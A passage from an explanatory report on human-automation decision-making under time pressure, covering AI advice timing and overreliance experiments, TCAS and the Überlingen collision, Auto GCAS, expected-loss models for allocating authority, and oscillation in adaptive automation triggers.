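| Before the first answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
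| After the first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance when the advice came first. But accuracy under pressure fell by 15 points for people without advice and only 3 for those with it, so much of the extra reliance was probably sensible. Under pressure, giving advice first also saved 14 seconds per puzzle compared with giving it afterwards, at about the same accuracy. Giving advice first suits work where speed matters most and occasionally accepting an AI error is tolerable. Where the AI's errors could be dangerous, giving advice afterwards may be worth the extra 14 seconds.

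An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance when advice came first. Participants alternated between blocks with and without a timer, and those who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after the timer was removed. Comparing separate groups, one with a timer and one without, avoids this carryover. If the same thing happens at work, people may not go back to checking advice carefully when a calm hour follows a hectic one.

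Participants who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, this group reached 70% accuracy when the advice came after their own answer and 55% when it came before. The other participants did about equally well either way, so a system could in principle identify people who overrely and show them advice only after they have answered.

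In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants first answered a spatial reasoning or counting problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. They followed the AI less when they had less time to consider its suggestion, which seems to contradict the other findings. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task.

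The results fit together if a deadline tends to preserve whichever answer the person has first. People who see the AI's answer first lack the time to move away from it, while those who form their own answer first lack the time to be persuaded. This explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment here varied both the order of the answers and the time for each phase. It implies that a designer cannot predict a deadline's effect without knowing when the operator sees the advice.

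### Experts and language models

Most of these participants were online workers or other non-experts. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, designed a test for professionals. Their 28 participants worked in pathology, most with at least 15 years' experience, and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the estimate of a real AI model. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed. The researchers measured reliance as:

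weight of advice = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A weight of 0 means the expert kept the original estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's. The measure suits estimates on a scale, where people can move part of the way towards the AI's answer, but it can also count changes that are not reliance. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the expert then answers 30%, the formula gives a weight of 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues collected the experts' estimates weeks apart, so the estimates would differ somewhat even without AI, and probably more when people hurry. A higher weight under time pressure would therefore not prove that the experts relied on the AI more.

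Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Acting as city councillors, 393 people read seven documents and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. They had 10 or 30 minutes. The score counted valid arguments, references and judgements about sources, minus errors:

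| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it late. The late group had little more than three minutes with it, and 38% of them said they could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal as a whole is well supported, but no difference between any two groups at 30 minutes was statistically significant. The evidence that early access helps when time is short is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms people who have more time.

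Early users gained little from the longer limit, perhaps because they didn't use it to develop their own arguments. In their essays, people who started alone produced about two more arguments of their own with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who had the chatbot from the start produced almost no more. This qualifies the finding by Rastogi and colleagues that extra time weakens anchoring, because it does so only if people use the time to think for themselves. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, which could matter if they later had to defend the decision or continue without AI.

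Zhi and colleagues did not measure overreliance, because their chatbot made no errors about the documents in testing. Better models give correct advice more often, so it makes more sense to follow them quickly, but their remaining errors may be harder for people to spot. We can't predict from an AI's accuracy alone how many of its errors an operator will stop in ten seconds.

### When the AI needs time too

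Many current models reason before they answer, which uses some of the time available before the deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested this without human participants. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system rejected a sample if the answer came late. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the model's late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time, because it reasoned longest when its answer was most useful. An AI's accuracy measured without a deadline can therefore be a misleading value of q for an operator who has one.

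Heavy use makes delays worse. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a smaller model from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%. The same could happen in an emergency if many operators asked for advice at once.

If the AI needs 8 of the 20 seconds available, the operator can use that time to study the case and form a first answer. This gives some of the protection of showing the advice only after the operator has answered, without taking extra time. The remaining 12 seconds must then be enough to read the advice, compare it with the first answer and act.

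## Deciding who has the final say when seconds count

An operator with ten seconds to consider an AI's advice can at least reject it. If the operator has only one or two seconds, the designer has to settle beforehand whose decision prevails and what happens if the operator has not decided.

The usual answer comes from human-centred automation, a design philosophy that developed largely in aviation. It holds that the human must keep final authority at all times, and that only the human may decide when a task changes hands. The highest level this allows on Sheridan and Verplank's scale is level 5, at which the computer waits for the human's approval before acting. The principle is reasonable because computers can fail or receive bad data, and the human usually has to answer for the result. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

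Inagaki accepts the principle for most situations but not all. People need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. As the engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988, someone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably manage without it. If the computer has to wait for a busy person's approval, its help may come too late. Inagaki therefore proposes situation-adaptive autonomy, in which authority passes to the automation when the human is unlikely to act in time. Designers should use calculation and experiment to decide when that is, because they cannot work it out from general principles.

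### Stopping or continuing a take-off

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew works out a decision speed, V1. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1, but take off on the remaining power and come back to land if it fails above V1.

The pilot must decide whether to reject a takeoff before the aircraft reaches the speed V1. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)* explains that if the first stopping action comes after V1, an aircraft on a runway of just sufficient length will run off the end. In an example from Business & Commercial Aviation (2019), starting to stop two seconds late adds 500 feet to the distance. According to Inagaki, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. The correct response to an "engine failure" alert also changes from stopping to continuing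 the takeoff once the aircraft passes V1.

The model starts when the alert appears. The engine may have failed, or the sensor may be wrong. The pilot may judge this correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate, and each wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation. Inagaki compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does, and proves that neither should always have authority:

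| Speed | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot |
| Between the two | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, if the pilot may hesitate | Computer |

The model also shows that a pilot who keeps authority throughout needs a display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so that the pilot doesn't have to interpret the alert. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did.

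The proof holds only for the situations and losses in the model, and real take-offs include other situations and losses. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, cites a 2017 MD-83 accident in which stopping above V1 was the right decision, but a computer that applied the V1 rule strictly would have continued the take-off.

Aviation has also saved time by leaving the decision to the pilot and using automation to carry it out faster. According to the insurance broker Gallagher (2026), training made pilots more inclined to continue the take-off, while manufacturers added automatic braking for rejected take-offs. Overruns after rejected take-offs are now rare. Inagaki suggests a similar division of work for a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded at once to a ground proximity warning but forgot that the speed brakes were still extended. Automation could have retracted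 the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting both at once.

### Comparing the expected losses

A simpler case shows how such a calculation works. An alarm sounds, and it is true with probability p = 0.5. Missing a real hazard costs M = 100, and a needless intervention costs N = 20. The automation acts on every alarm. The human responds correctly and in time to a share h of the true alarms, and wrongly acts on a share f = 0.3 of the false ones. The expected losses are:

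automation = (1 − p) × N = 0.5 × 20 = 10

human = p × (1 − h) × M + (1 − p) × f × N = 50 × (1 − h) + 3

The automation does better when 10 is less than 50 × (1 − h) + 3. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 50 gives 1 − h > 0.14, so authority should go to the automation once h falls below 0.86. In general:

threshold for h = 1 − (1 − p) ÷ p × (1 − f) × N ÷ M

The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the alarm. The last column of the table converts the threshold into time for the operators in the earlier time-margin calculation, whose response times had a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The conversion assumes that every response made in time is correct and that f stays at 0.3.

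| True alarms | Automation's expected loss | Threshold for h | Automation does better with less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | None; the human always does better | – |
| 20% | 16 | 0.44 | 2.8 seconds |
| 50% | 10 | 0.86 | 5.1 seconds |
| 80% | 4 | 0.965 | 7.4 seconds |
| 90% | 2 | 0.984 | 8.8 seconds |

When fewer than about 12% of alarms are true, even a human who never responds in time does better than automation that always acts, because the needless interventions together do more harm than the missed hazards. Raising the penalty for a needless intervention from 20 to 60 lowers the threshold at p = 0.5 from 0.86 to 0.58.

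Designers can easily overestimate p, the probability that an alarm is true, by confusing it with the sensor's accuracy. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the sensor detects 99% of the dangerous ones but gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it will detect 99 hazards and give 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms will be true. To reach 50%, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 1,000 safe situations.

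Another option is to let the automation act unless the human vetoes it. A slow response then no longer causes a missed hazard, but a wrong veto does. Suppose the human correctly vetoes 70% of the false alarms and wrongly vetoes a share w of the true ones. The expected loss is 3 + 50w, which is lower than for automation without a veto as long as w is below 0.14. But a veto also takes time, so when very little time is left, the automation in effect always acts.

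A simulation that Inagaki describes gives some support to this arrangement for slower processes. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled how operators and automation would shut off a pipe after a tube ruptured in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Allowing a veto gave the shortest expected completion time. Letting the computer act first and inform the operators afterwards put the least mental load on them.

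### Warning the driver or acting for them

In cars, the choice is often between a warning and automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The chance that a warning prevents the crash is:

chance of detecting the danger × chance of noticing that the driver has not braked × chance that the driver responds to the warning

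Automatic braking removes the last of the three factors. If the factors were 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning would prevent 75% of crashes and automatic braking 94%. In this model, automatic braking can never prevent fewer crashes than a warning, but that follows from the assumption that the brakes always work, not from data. False alarms are equally likely in both designs, but they are more dangerous with automatic braking because the car behind may hit a car that brakes for no reason.

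The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting more information before it acts. In a warning system, this delay leaves the driver less time to respond, but automatic braking doesn't have to allow time for a driver's response. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest when the computer can reliably detect the danger only at the last moment.

Inagaki and Sheridan's second example is a driver about to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle. The car can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel or block the movement completely. In the motorway episode, the car blocked the driver's steering towards the van. Blocking is the most effective of the three if the computer is right, but if it has detected a van that is not there, the driver cannot override it. A stiff wheel prevents fewer accidents, but a determined driver can still turn it.

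Drivers in simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept automation that blocked lane changes, although blocking was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let automation do what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. The computer never made a mistake in the experiments, so drivers might be less willing to accept either design on the road. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray had already warned in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999) that people might not accept a transfer of authority merely because it made the system safer.

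A less rigid approach lets the driver and the automation settle their differences as they drive. Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues call this arbitration in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, and compare it to a fast negotiation over the manoeuvre, the path and the controls. Arbitration could avoid abrupt changes, but it still needs a rule for disagreements that aren't settled in time. Inagaki describes what can happen without one. As an Airbus approached Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the setting. The pilot pushed down, the autopilot countered by pulling up harder, and the aircraft crashed.

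### Two orders at Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, that detects nearby aircraft. It first sounds a traffic advisory, alerting the crew to a possible conflict. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre and, according to Inagaki, should start it within 5 seconds. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, says the calculation already includes a standard delay for the pilot, so a slower response uses up part of the safety margin.

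On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives these times:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe receives a conflict alert but cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
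| 103 | Last moment to order a normal descent that would keep the required separation |
| 50 | Traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Tupolev starts down; TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
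| 13 | Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller gave the order a minute too late to keep the required separation, but early enough to prevent a collision. He was working alone at two workstations and had been trying to telephone an airport about a delayed flight. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. His radar picture did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to the delayed flight, believing he had solved the problem.

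Either the controller's order or the TCAS instruction would probably have worked on its own. BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. It also concludes that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend. The crew had no clear rule for whether to follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted.

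Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main system for avoiding collisions. International guidance told pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority", which is close to the principle of human-centred automation. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with TCAS, because a pilot has no better basis for a decision than the system. In the dark, with the aircraft closing at more than 700 knots, neither crew could judge the collision risk by eye. A co-pilot without duties on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain had no doubt that the controller was right.

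TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only if at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least 4 remained, and the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft descended together, and the BFU found that they never met these conditions.

After the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires this, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. The rules therefore give the computer's decision priority, though the pilot is still physically able to ignore it. Inagaki places TCAS only at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests a single option, which shows that a system's level on the scale is a poor guide to its authority.

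Pilots do not always comply with the rule. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation in 2015. Seven were in the most severe category, and in two of those a crew had not followed an advisory and only luck prevented a collision. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), EUROCONTROL ranked such failures among Europe's top five operational hazards. Some pilots misread the instruction. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was told to adjust the rate of climb and increased it sharply, nearly causing a collision.

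Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*. The manoeuvre then no longer depends on the pilot's reaction time. Such a system would also have removed the choice that the Tupolev's crew faced, if they had left it on.

### Waiting until the pilot could hardly act

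The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft goes further. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. It continually calculates an escape manoeuvre and carries it out the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. The U.S. Air Force describes the manoeuvre as an abrupt roll to upright followed by a pull of about five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In the version Inagaki describes, a "pull up" warning comes first, and the computer does not intervene if the pilot responds strongly enough.

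Waiting until the last instant changes both sides of the expected-loss calculation. By then, the computer can be nearly certain that the aircraft will hit the ground, so p is high, and the pilot has almost no time left, so h is close to zero. A pilot who is flying low on purpose keeps control until that instant. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the system is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness under high acceleration, become disoriented, or fixed their attention on a target. Such a pilot might not notice a warning.

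AFRL attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. In U.S. Air Force tests that ended in 2010, the ground collision avoidance system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the system works under the test conditions, but even if the recoveries were independent, the results would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. The Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in 2013, and by May 2016 it had credited the system with saving four pilots. The F-35 followed in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work continues to expand and upgrade the F-16 system.

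The designs differ in what happens if the human does nothing:

| Design | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected take-off | Pilot | Pilot, with automatic braking | Take-off continues |
| TCAS, flown by hand | Computer, by rule | Pilot | Aircraft stays on course |
| TCAS on the A380 and A350 | Computer, by rule | Autopilot | Aircraft avoids the other one |
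| Auto GCAS | Computer | Computer | Aircraft pulls up |

Developers now want to extend the idea to missiles. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that test pilots used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile, and Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project with Auto GCAS. Both systems must act when time is short, but a missile alarm is harder to make reliable than a terrain alarm. Terrain is fixed and mapped, while a missile moves and an enemy can try to deceive the sensors. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore weak evidence for giving an AI the same authority over missile defence.

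### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection to giving a computer the final say is that it may act on a false alarm. A Boeing 747 captain told AIN (2015) about a take-off from Tokyo in which a red alert about the flaps appeared just before V1. He continued, and the aircraft climbed safely. Mechanics later found a faulty switch. A computer that stopped for every such alert would have braked a heavy aircraft at high speed needlessly. The captain realised only above 10,000 feet that a real flap error would have set off the alert much earlier, when he first applied take-off power. A computer could have made that check immediately if its designers had thought of it. To limit the harm from false alarms, the computer should therefore check the alert against other information, wait as long as possible before acting, and choose interventions that do little harm when they are wrong.

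That reply depends on the other information being sound, and a dangerous situation can disable several sensors at once. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's errors about the traffic and about the driver are independent. If two sensors each fail in 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If half of the failures have a shared cause, such as ice or heavy spray, both fail in about one case in 200. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would not help much. The 737 MAX's automation had authority but no independent check, and it repeatedly acted on a faulty reading.

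Designers can use different kinds of sensor and let the automation withdraw when the sensors disagree, but the human then gets control back when the situation is hardest to understand, as happened on Air France 447. Leaving the final say with the human solves the problem only if the human has better information than the computer. A driver who can see an empty road has good grounds to override a false obstacle alarm, but the crews over Überlingen did not have better information than their computers.

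A person may also have to answer for an action that the computer chose. Amy Pritchett, who studied control modes in airline operations, argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that humans cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Automation may act freely, while they have to detect subtle problems and take over instantly. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that formal authority does not make this fair. If no one had time to act, it may be wrong to blame the operator just for having the authority to do so.

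A clear rule can help with both versions of the problem. BFU quotes a TCAS guide warning that pilots might hesitate to follow an advisory for fear of scrutiny afterwards. Once regulators require pilots to follow advisories, a pilot who leaves an assigned altitude to do so has followed the rules. For automation that acts by itself, the law or contract would similarly have to move responsibility to the manufacturer or the organisation that switched it on, so that the human is not blamed for actions they had no power over.

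The remaining objection is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Pritchett adds that most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the operator. The objection is serious for automation that leaves people only the difficult decisions, but weaker against Auto GCAS, which leaves normal flying to the pilot and acts only at the last moment. Such a system could still encourage pilots to take more risks or wait for it to rescue them. Inagaki lists such reliance among the effects that designers should examine before putting a system into use.

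### Meaningful human control and time

In debates about autonomous weapons, many people demand meaningful human control, by which they mean that someone must understand what the system is doing and be able to change the outcome, not merely press a button. Neerincx and colleagues add that such control depends on when people decide and how long they have to make an informed judgement, as well as on who decides. A three-second veto window gives little control to operators whose median response time is three seconds, because half of them will miss it even if they need no extra time to think.

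If the last few seconds leave people too little time to decide, they can decide earlier. Neerincx and colleagues advise planners to identify when humans should supervise, intervene or take authority, especially for decisions with ethical or other serious consequences. They also recommend agreeing beforehand how much the automation may do and what it should report. A team could then spend its time on decisions that need judgement while the automation carries out what the team has already agreed. These recommendations come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they still need testing in operations.

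Aviation already works partly in this way. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must obey TCAS immediately, even if air traffic control instructs otherwise. Pilots have almost no discretion during the manoeuvre, but people exercised control earlier, when they designed and tested the system and wrote the rule. They had years to consider a choice that the crews over Überlingen had 36 seconds to make. Nobody deciding that early can foresee every situation, so the rule keeps its exception for an advisory that would endanger the aircraft.

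Automation can also give people more time. The Royal Australian Air Force draws this lesson from an autonomous landing system that handled a real emergency after an aircraft lost cabin pressure. Such a system can take over the flying and free the crew to think about everything else. It also calls for clear authority and fallback options, because a crew that does not know whether it can take back control gains little from the extra time.

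The timing of the decision matters most with weapons. Inagaki describes the Aegis ship defence system, which has a manual mode, a mode in which the computer prepares the weapon but an operator must press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to act. In the automatic mode, the crew's last informed decision may be the choice of mode. That choice gives them meaningful control only if they make it while they can still judge what else is in the area, they know what the system will fire at, and they can switch it back when the situation changes.

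## Choosing when and how often control changes hands

An Aegis crew chooses its mode before an attack, but in most work control passes back and forth during an ordinary shift with nobody in danger. The designer has to decide whether the operator or the system starts each switch, and what prompts it. In adaptable automation the operator changes the division of work, and in adaptive automation the system does. An adaptable autopilot takes over when the pilot presses a button, while an adaptive one might take over when the pilot starts making mistakes.

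### Who starts the switch

With adaptable automation, operators start a switch themselves, so they know it is coming and can prepare. According to the National Academies, this kind of automation can lead to more trust, better awareness of the situation and wider acceptance. They cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, in which adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and preference, although few studies had compared the two.

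But a busy operator may never get round to making the change, so Rouse expected that the aid would often have to start the switch. In the NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, Prinzel (2003) builds on this argument and proposes that automation should step in only when the work exceeds what the pilot can handle. The argument applies only to handing work to the automation, since an operator with little to do has time to take work back. A designer could therefore let the automation take on work by itself but leave the operator to take it back, perhaps with a reminder for operators whose attention has drifted.

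*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes another mixture, in which the system switches control by default and operators can override it when they see a need and have the time. This improved performance in simulated work with a robotic arm.

### What triggers it

If the system starts the switch, it needs a trigger:

| Trigger | Example | In favour | Against |
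|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Traffic passes an agreed number of aircraft | Easy to announce and rehearse | Designers have to foresee it |
| Workload | Operator has too many open tasks | Addresses the problem directly | Hard to measure, and the automation changes it |
| Performance | Steering error exceeds a limit | Measures what counts in the end | Reacts only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signal | Heart rate or pupil size rises | Continuous, with no effort from the operator | Responds to much besides workload |
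| Schedule | Ten minutes of manual control per shift | Predictable, with nothing to measure | May come at a bad moment |

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, considered several of these triggers for fighter aircraft. They thought nobody could list every relevant event. They saw a more serious problem with a limit on performance, because fighter pilots are on board largely to deal with the unexpected, and nobody can specify in advance what efficient flying looks like. A computer might mistake a deliberate manoeuvre for poor control. They preferred to combine information about the pilot's state and performance with data about the aircraft.

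Physiological signals can fail when the operator most needs help. Hilburn measured pupil size, which tends to grow with mental effort, in a study of adaptive automation under varying traffic. Under heavy traffic, pupil size was about the same whether the automation was always on or always off, perhaps because the pupils had already reached their limit. If so, a trigger based on pupil size could detect that the operator was busy, but not whether the automation was helping.

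*Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* (2013) reports that a heart-rate trigger caused many more switches than a performance trigger. Adaptive automation improved performance on the main task by 6% on average but did not improve performance on the secondary task. Lagu's Purdue University dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, which seems to belong to the same line of research, tested each trigger with a complete or a partial change in the division of work. People made more than twice as many errors when the heart-rate trigger was combined with partial changes as they did with the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Because the errors depended on both the trigger and the type of change, a designer has to test the two together.

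Adaptive automation can produce better results outside the laboratory. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study by De Greef and colleagues, which found that it significantly improved efficiency in a real command-and-control setting.

### Seconds or minutes between switches

Most early experiments left the automation on or off for at least 10 minutes. Scallen and colleagues thought this too slow for combat flying, since pilots in the Gulf War often spent less than 30 seconds over a target and dropped other tasks during that time. They therefore tested much shorter periods with six experienced pilots in a simulator.

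The pilots had to keep a moving cursor on a target, balance the fuel in two tanks and reset lights and gauges. They always did the fuel and monitoring tasks by hand. The tracking task alternated between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty, in nine five-minute runs. In one out of ten automated periods, the automation failed and the pilots had to take over tracking early, so they had to monitor the automation.

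Manual tracking was most accurate with 15-second periods and significantly worse with 60-second ones, although Scallen and colleagues had expected the rapid switching to disrupt the pilots. The pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort at 15 seconds, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Scallen and colleagues still concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance, which fits the pilots' comments better than their tracking results. Three of the five who completed a questionnaire said they could not track at their best immediately after a switch.

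Short periods of manual control may have helped because they ended before accuracy declined, not because switching itself was beneficial. In the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, the length of the cycle made no difference to tracking, so the extra errors in the longer cycles came later, as the pilots went on tracking by hand. The manual and automatic periods were always equally long, so the experiment cannot show whether pilots would have done as well with 15 seconds of manual work and a longer rest.

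A switch can also worsen performance on another task. In those same 15 seconds, the pilots tended to manage the fuel less accurately when the tracking was harder. An analyst who had measured only tracking, or averaged the fuel error over the whole run, would have missed this. With six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed other harmful effects. Every run also involved switching, so the results can't be compared with leaving one side in control.

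In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned control to people to keep them alert. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while watching an automated engine display for failures. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had monitored poorly did. For the remaining participants, the task stayed automated throughout.

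During the first 40 minutes of automation, all groups detected few of its failures. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more once the automation was back in control. A fixed schedule therefore helped without anyone having to measure performance. The manual period may have reminded people what the engine readings meant, or it may have broken the monotony. Testing another group with a different kind of break could have distinguished these explanations.

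The two experiments support switching control for different purposes. Brief automatic periods can relieve an operator when work peaks, while occasional longer manual periods can restore attention and, according to the National Academies, help people keep their skills. Neither experiment supports constant switching all day. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* calls cycling between manual and automatic control a problematic long-term strategy because of the disruption from each handover. That disruption depends on how much the operator has to catch up on. A pilot can see where a cursor is at a glance, but Bainbridge's plant operators needed far longer to catch up.

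### When the automation switches itself off again

Using workload to trigger handovers can start an unintended cycle. The operator becomes overloaded, so the automation takes over a task. The workload drops, so the automation gives the task back, and the operator is overloaded again. Scallen and colleagues warned that pilots might find such a system so distracting that they would turn it off. They also pointed out that regaining manual control adds work, which could be enough to trigger the next switch.

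An invented example shows how the cycle arises. A system estimates the operator's workload every 10 seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. One task adds 30 points when the operator does it by hand and 5 when the automation does it. The rest of the workload comes from other tasks. The simplest rule turns the automation on above 70 and off below 70. A better rule turns it on above 70 but off only below 40. The last column adds a minimum dwell time, which blocks any new switch for 60 seconds after the previous one. Each entry gives the workload just before any switch:

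| Second | Other tasks | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 | 45 | 75, on | 75, on | 75, on |
| 20 | 50 | 55, off | 55 | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 80, on | 55 | 55 |
| 40 | 45 | 50, off | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 45 | 75, on | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 35, off | 35, off | 35 |
| 70 | 45 | 75, on | 75, on | 50 |
| 80 | 45 | 50, off | 50 | 50 |
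| 90 | 30 | 60 | 35, off | 35, off |
| Switches | | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Between 20 and 50 seconds, the other tasks hardly change, yet the single threshold causes a switch at every reading. It does so whenever the load from other tasks lies in this range:

threshold − manual load < other tasks < threshold − automated load

Here the range is 40 to 65. Within it, the operator has too much to do without the automation and too little to justify keeping it on, so neither state can last. Two thresholds solve this only if they are far enough apart:

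gap between thresholds ≥ manual load − automated load

In the example, the gap between the thresholds has to be at least 25 points. With thresholds of 70 and 60, control would still oscillate whenever the other tasks added between 40 and 55 points. If regaining control temporarily adds another 10 points to the operator's load, the gap has to grow to 35, or the dwell time has to be longer than the extra load lasts.

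The dwell time removes two more switches by keeping control where it is during a brief lull. Scallen and colleagues proposed such a minimum, which they called a moratorium, but their results do not show how long it should be. A long minimum can leave the operator without help. If the other tasks jumped to 65 at 100 seconds, the operator would face a workload of 95 and the automation could not step in until 150 seconds. The minimum should therefore never block an emergency action or the operator's own command.

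Designers can also choose a trigger that the automation does not affect. The number of aircraft in a sector stays the same whoever handles them, so a rule based on it cannot oscillate in this way, although it still needs two thresholds if the number fluctuates around the limit. The system can also estimate what the workload would be without automation, and return the task only when the operator could manage that workload.

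In the 2013 experiments on triggers, the level of automation was still switching after 30 minutes. *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* interprets this as a sign that adaptive automation stays useful over longer periods. That may be right if the work kept changing, but a system caught in a cycle would also keep switching. To tell the two apart, an analyst can compare the times of the switches with changes in the work.

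### Fitting a request into other work

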